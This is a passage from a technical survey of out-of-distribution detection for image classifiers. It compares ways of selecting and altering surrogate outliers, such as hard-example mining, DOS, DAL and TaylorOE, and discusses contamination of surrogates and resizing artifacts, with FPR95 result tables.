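Mining estimates the center from the ID images, then keeps only auxiliary images whose distance from it falls between two limits. The lower limit removes stray ID images, and the upper limit removes uninformative outliers. Chen and colleagues prove that mining reduces the number of ID images needed from about $d/\gamma^2$ to about $d/\gamma^4$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ measures the gap between the cluster and the outliers. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 3.16$, the number falls from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

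The general theorem requires the number of auxiliary images to grow like $e^{C\gamma^4}$, which in this example is at least $e^{100}$ if the constant $C$ is 1 or more. If the useful outliers surround the cluster evenly, about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ auxiliary images are enough, or 100,000 for $\nu = 10\%$. The argument for hard outliers is therefore much stronger when they also cover every side of the cluster.

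In the experiments, Chen and colleagues varied how many of the hardest candidates they skipped. Average FPR95 on six outlier sets, in percent, was:

| Share skipped ($q$) | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 2.2 | 44.4 |
| 12.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 |

The easiest candidates, in the bottom row, were worse than moderately hard ones for all three classifiers. The hardest were best for house numbers but not for CIFAR. Chen and colleagues explain that 80 Million Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, so some of the hardest "outliers" for CIFAR-10 would be real ships and dogs. When they drew candidates from a shrunken version of ImageNet, which has far fewer near-duplicates, using the hardest ones without skipping any was best for all three classifiers.

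A developer might not find the best value of $q$. Chen and colleagues chose it using a separate sample from 80 Million Tiny Images and so skipped 50% for CIFAR-100, although the classifier would have accepted fewer test outliers if they had skipped 12.5%. Even so, mining did much better than random selection, which had an FPR95 of 51.5% with otherwise identical training.

### Variety

Hendrycks and colleagues tested variety by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as surrogate outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most outliers and raises few false alarms. The area was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. But more classes also meant more images, so this test does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of dataset size.

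Two of their other results separate them better. Using CIFAR-10 as surrogate outliers for CIFAR-100 hardly helped, although it supplies 50,000 training images. A sample of 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. Size seems to matter more for generated surrogates, since Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection kept improving substantially as they generated more.

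Selecting only the hardest outliers can reduce variety. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, divided 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images into six clusters of similar pictures. The hardest images came disproportionately from some clusters, with nearly twice as many from one as from another. The rejector they trained on an equal mix of surrogates from all six clusters had a much lower FPR95 than the one they trained on surrogates from a single cluster.

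Their method, DOS (Diverse Outlier Sampling), looks for surrogates that are both hard and varied. At each training step it does the following:

1. It scales the features of all candidates to length 1, so that the images with the longest feature vectors do not dominate the grouping.
2. It divides the candidates into as many clusters as it needs surrogates, 64 in the main experiments.
3. It takes from each cluster the image with the lowest probability of the reject class.

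Three selection rules with the same reject-class loss gave these average FPR95 values, in percent:

| Selection | CIFAR-100, from Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, from shrunken ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes, from the other 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9 | 7.6 | 28.5 |
| Hardest overall | 50.2 | 8.0 | 52.6 |
| Hardest in each cluster | 24.4 | 3.2 | 20.7 |

Choosing the hardest images overall was worse than choosing at random in all three tests, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. Pool size may explain part of the disagreement in the first column. Chen and colleagues drew from 80 million images, whereas Jiang and colleagues had 300,000 and so probably kept selecting the same few kinds of hard image.

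The benefit of DOS also varied across test sets. With Tiny Images as the pool, DOS reduced FPR95 from 38.1% under random selection to 8.2% on shrunken LSUN scenes, and from 42.2% to 10.3% on iSUN. These are two of the sets most suspected of containing traces of resizing. Without them, the average advantage of DOS shrinks from 15.5 points to 7.8. On Places365, DOS did worse than random selection, accepting 59.6% of the outliers compared with 54.9%.

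Changing the pool made a larger difference on Places365. FPR95 was 23.9% with random selection from shrunken ImageNet and 12.7% with DOS. No selection rule can add pictures that the pool lacks, so a developer who expects unfamiliar objects in familiar scenery should first check that the pool contains such scenery.

Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ten ImageNet classes. The best scoring method without surrogates averaged an FPR95 of 9.5%, compared with 4.1% for outlier exposure and 3.4% for DOS. Pretraining left less room for improvement, but surrogates still cut the remaining errors by more than half.

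### Preparing for outliers that the surrogates do not match

However carefully a developer selects surrogates, real outliers will differ from them. The bound described earlier includes this difference as the Wasserstein distance $W$. In the same paper as the bound, Wang and colleagues propose DAL (Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning), which trains on altered surrogates to try to reduce the effect of this difference.

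Each surrogate can be pictured as a point. DAL may move the points anywhere, as long as the average distance moved is at most $\rho$. With 100 points and $\rho = 1$, it could move every point by 1, or move a single point by 100 and leave the others in place. All the arrangements it can reach form a Wasserstein ball with radius $\rho$ around the original surrogates. DAL trains the network on the arrangement that causes the highest loss.

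If the network does well on that arrangement, it does at least as well on every other one in the ball. In the notation used earlier, the bound becomes

$$R_{\text{real}} \leq \min_w\big(R_{\text{in}}(w) + \gamma R_{\rho}(w)\big) + \gamma\, L\, \max\big(0,\ W(p_{\text{out}}, p_{\text{sur}}) - \rho\big) + \text{sampling error}$$

where $R_\rho(w)$ is the highest average loss within the ball. If the real outliers are at a distance of 12 and $\rho$ is 10, the remaining distance is 2. The price is a higher first term, because the network has to handle harder surrogates.

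Searching through all arrangements is impossible, so DAL changes each surrogate separately. It adds a small random vector to the surrogate's features and adjusts that vector in ten steps to increase the loss, with a penalty for distance that rises whenever the average movement exceeds $\rho$. DAL makes these changes in the network's feature space, so an altered surrogate need not correspond to any possible photograph.

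Compared with outlier exposure, DAL with 80 Million Tiny Images as surrogates lowered average FPR95 from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. The gain again varied by outlier set. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4% for house numbers but only from 54.3% to 49.4% for Places365.

The same paper includes a near-outlier test with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. FPR95 was 29.4% for outlier exposure and 25.5% for DAL. POEM, another method that selects among candidate surrogates, did better than outlier exposure on the conventional outlier sets (2.8% against 4.7%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (35.1%). A selection rule that looks good on conventional outliers may therefore be poor for near ones, although POEM differs from outlier exposure in other ways too.

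A developer cannot calculate the right size for the ball from the theory, because $W$ depends on outliers that nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues chose $\rho$ with validation data. The radius $\rho$ also has an upper limit, which is the distance between the surrogates and the ID images. If $\rho$ equals or exceeds that distance, the ball contains the ID images, and the network would have to be both confident and unconfident about them.

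### When the surrogates include known classes

Large collections reach that limit without any deliberate change if some of their pictures show known classes. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the damage by mixing ID images into the surrogates on purpose. They compared ordinary outlier exposure with a modified loss of their own, TaylorOE. Average FPR95 in percent, using the energy score, was:

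| Share of surrogates that are real outliers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1 | 11.4 | 82.3 | 61.3 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 8.7 | 78.0 | 50.9 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 5.2 | 57.8 | 42.8 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 50.1 | 41.5 |

Without surrogates, FPR95 was 33.4% for CIFAR-10 and 74.7% for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, using a surrogate set with 90% or more ID images was worse than using no surrogates, but a set with half ID images still helped a lot.

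The density ratio explains why. Let $r$ be the ratio of ID images to real outliers at some point, and let $\pi$ be the share of real outliers among the surrogates. If the stray images are a random sample of ID images, the contaminated set changes the ratio to

$$\frac{r}{(1-\pi)\,r + \pi}$$

This still rises with $r$, so an ideal rejector would rank all images in the same order as before, but the differences become very small. At $\pi = 5\%$, a ratio of 100 becomes 1.05, while a ratio of 1 stays at 1. A real network has to learn that small difference from a limited number of images.

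Mining makes contamination worse because it selects the hardest candidates, and ID images are the hardest. Suppose 20,000 of 400,000 candidates, or 5%, show known classes. If they all rank among the hardest 100,000, they make up 20% of the selected surrogates. They may also come mostly from a few classes, which would change the order of images as well. Contamination therefore limits how close to the ID data surrogates can usefully be, which fits the results of both Chen and Doorenbos.

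TaylorOE reduces the influence of surrogates about which the classifier is almost certain, on the assumption that many of them are really ID images. It replaces the logarithm in the outlier exposure loss with the first $t$ terms of its series:

$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

(The paper prints $n!$ in the denominator, but the series has $n$.) The logarithm grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, whereas the shortened sum levels off. With ten classes and $t = 20$, ordinary outlier exposure lowers the top logit of a surrogate with 99.9% confidence in proportion to 0.90, and the shortened version lowers it in proportion to only 0.002. For a surrogate with 50% confidence, the values are 0.40 and 0.26.

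This works against rejecting shared-background outliers. In the earlier ship example, open water received 98% confidence, so TaylorOE would give it little weight too, and its top logit would fall in proportion to 0.04 instead of 0.88. Fukuda and Aizawa give a similar reason for their mixed results from combining TaylorOE with a method that generates difficult surrogates.

### Three meanings of "near"

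Much of the advice above is to choose surrogates that are near the known classes but not in them. However, "near" can mean similar in meaning, background or the network's features, and different images qualify under each definition.

For a classifier trained to recognize ships, an outlier can be near in meaning, like a canoe in a garage, or near in background, like open sea. In feature space, the nearest outliers are the pictures the network currently represents most like ships. If the network relies on water, these would include pictures of open sea, so mining would select them if the pool had any. Once training had weakened the link between water and "ship", mining would select other pictures, perhaps canoes. The main advantage of using closeness in feature space over a fixed choice is that the selected outliers change with the classifier's mistakes.

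The three kinds of closeness also carry different risks of contamination. Surrogates close in meaning are risky where class boundaries are vague, as with "truck" and "pickup truck". Surrogates close in feature space are the riskiest, because the images closest to an ID image are other ID images. Pictures of familiar scenery are safer as long as they contain no known object.

The next table compares each type of surrogate with using none. A dash marks a combination that the papers on that type did not measure.

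| Surrogates | Shared-background outliers | Near in meaning | Far or conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, varied photograph collections | – | Better | Much better |
| Narrow collections | Better on Waterbirds, worse on CelebA | Worse | Mixed |
| Hard images selected from a collection | – | Better, but POEM trailed outlier exposure | Usually better |
| Surrogates moved in feature space (DAL) | – | Better | Much better |
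| Object erased and inpainted (KIRBY) | – | – | Much better |
| Object replaced by a generator (SONA) | – | Better | Better |
| Object distorted or shuffled (ASCOOD) | Better | Better | Better |

The first column has the most gaps. Its main evidence comes from ASCOOD's results and Regmi's tests of car photographs as surrogates. DAL and the selection methods were tested on Places365, among other outliers, but only some of the scenes in Places365 are familiar from training.

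These gaps make it hard to say which kind of closeness matters most. SONA's ablation supports keeping the background, while the results on Tiny Images and shrunken ImageNet support variety. These findings are compatible, because a large collection probably contains many familiar backgrounds, and surrogates made from every training photograph vary as much as the training backgrounds do. A useful experiment would hold the number of surrogates fixed, vary how many have familiar backgrounds, and test the rejector on unfamiliar objects against both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds.

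### When test outliers resemble the surrogates

A rejector can have a low error on a new outlier set without having learned anything general. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 0.2% of house numbers after training on other house numbers. If that had been the only test, the method would have looked almost perfect. Training and testing on separate outlier datasets avoids this extreme case, but the datasets can still share content or processing.

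Some of the best published figures may be due to surrogates and test outliers having been processed in similar ways. When Jiang and colleagues drew surrogates for CIFAR-100 from shrunken ImageNet, FPR95 on shrunken LSUN was 0.0% whether they selected images at random, took the hardest ones or used DOS. On Places365, the same three rules gave 23.9%, 29.1% and 12.7%. The surrogates and the shrunken LSUN images had both been greatly reduced in size, so traces of resizing may explain the gap, as with KIRBY.

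To measure the effect of resizing, Doorenbos and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers on the same kind of generated surrogates and changed only how they shrank the images. Average FPR95 was 48.8% with nearest-neighbor resizing, which copies single pixels, and 33.5% with bilinear resizing, which blends adjacent ones. Performance dropped sharply when training and testing used different methods. For their own surrogates, choosing one of the two methods at random for each image lowered FPR95 from 18.6% to 12.8%, presumably because the traces left by resizing became a less reliable cue.

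The change in resizing made a 15-point difference, about as much as the average gain from DOS over random selection on Tiny Images. Studies that compare surrogate sets without matching the processing may therefore attribute an effect of processing to image content.

Overlap in content is harder to control, because a collection of millions of photographs includes something similar to almost any test outlier. A stricter test would remove one kind of content from the pool, such as all pictures of water, and then measure how well a rejector trained on the rest handles pictures of open sea. Comparing it with a rejector trained on the full pool would show how much the latter's success depends on having seen similar outliers.
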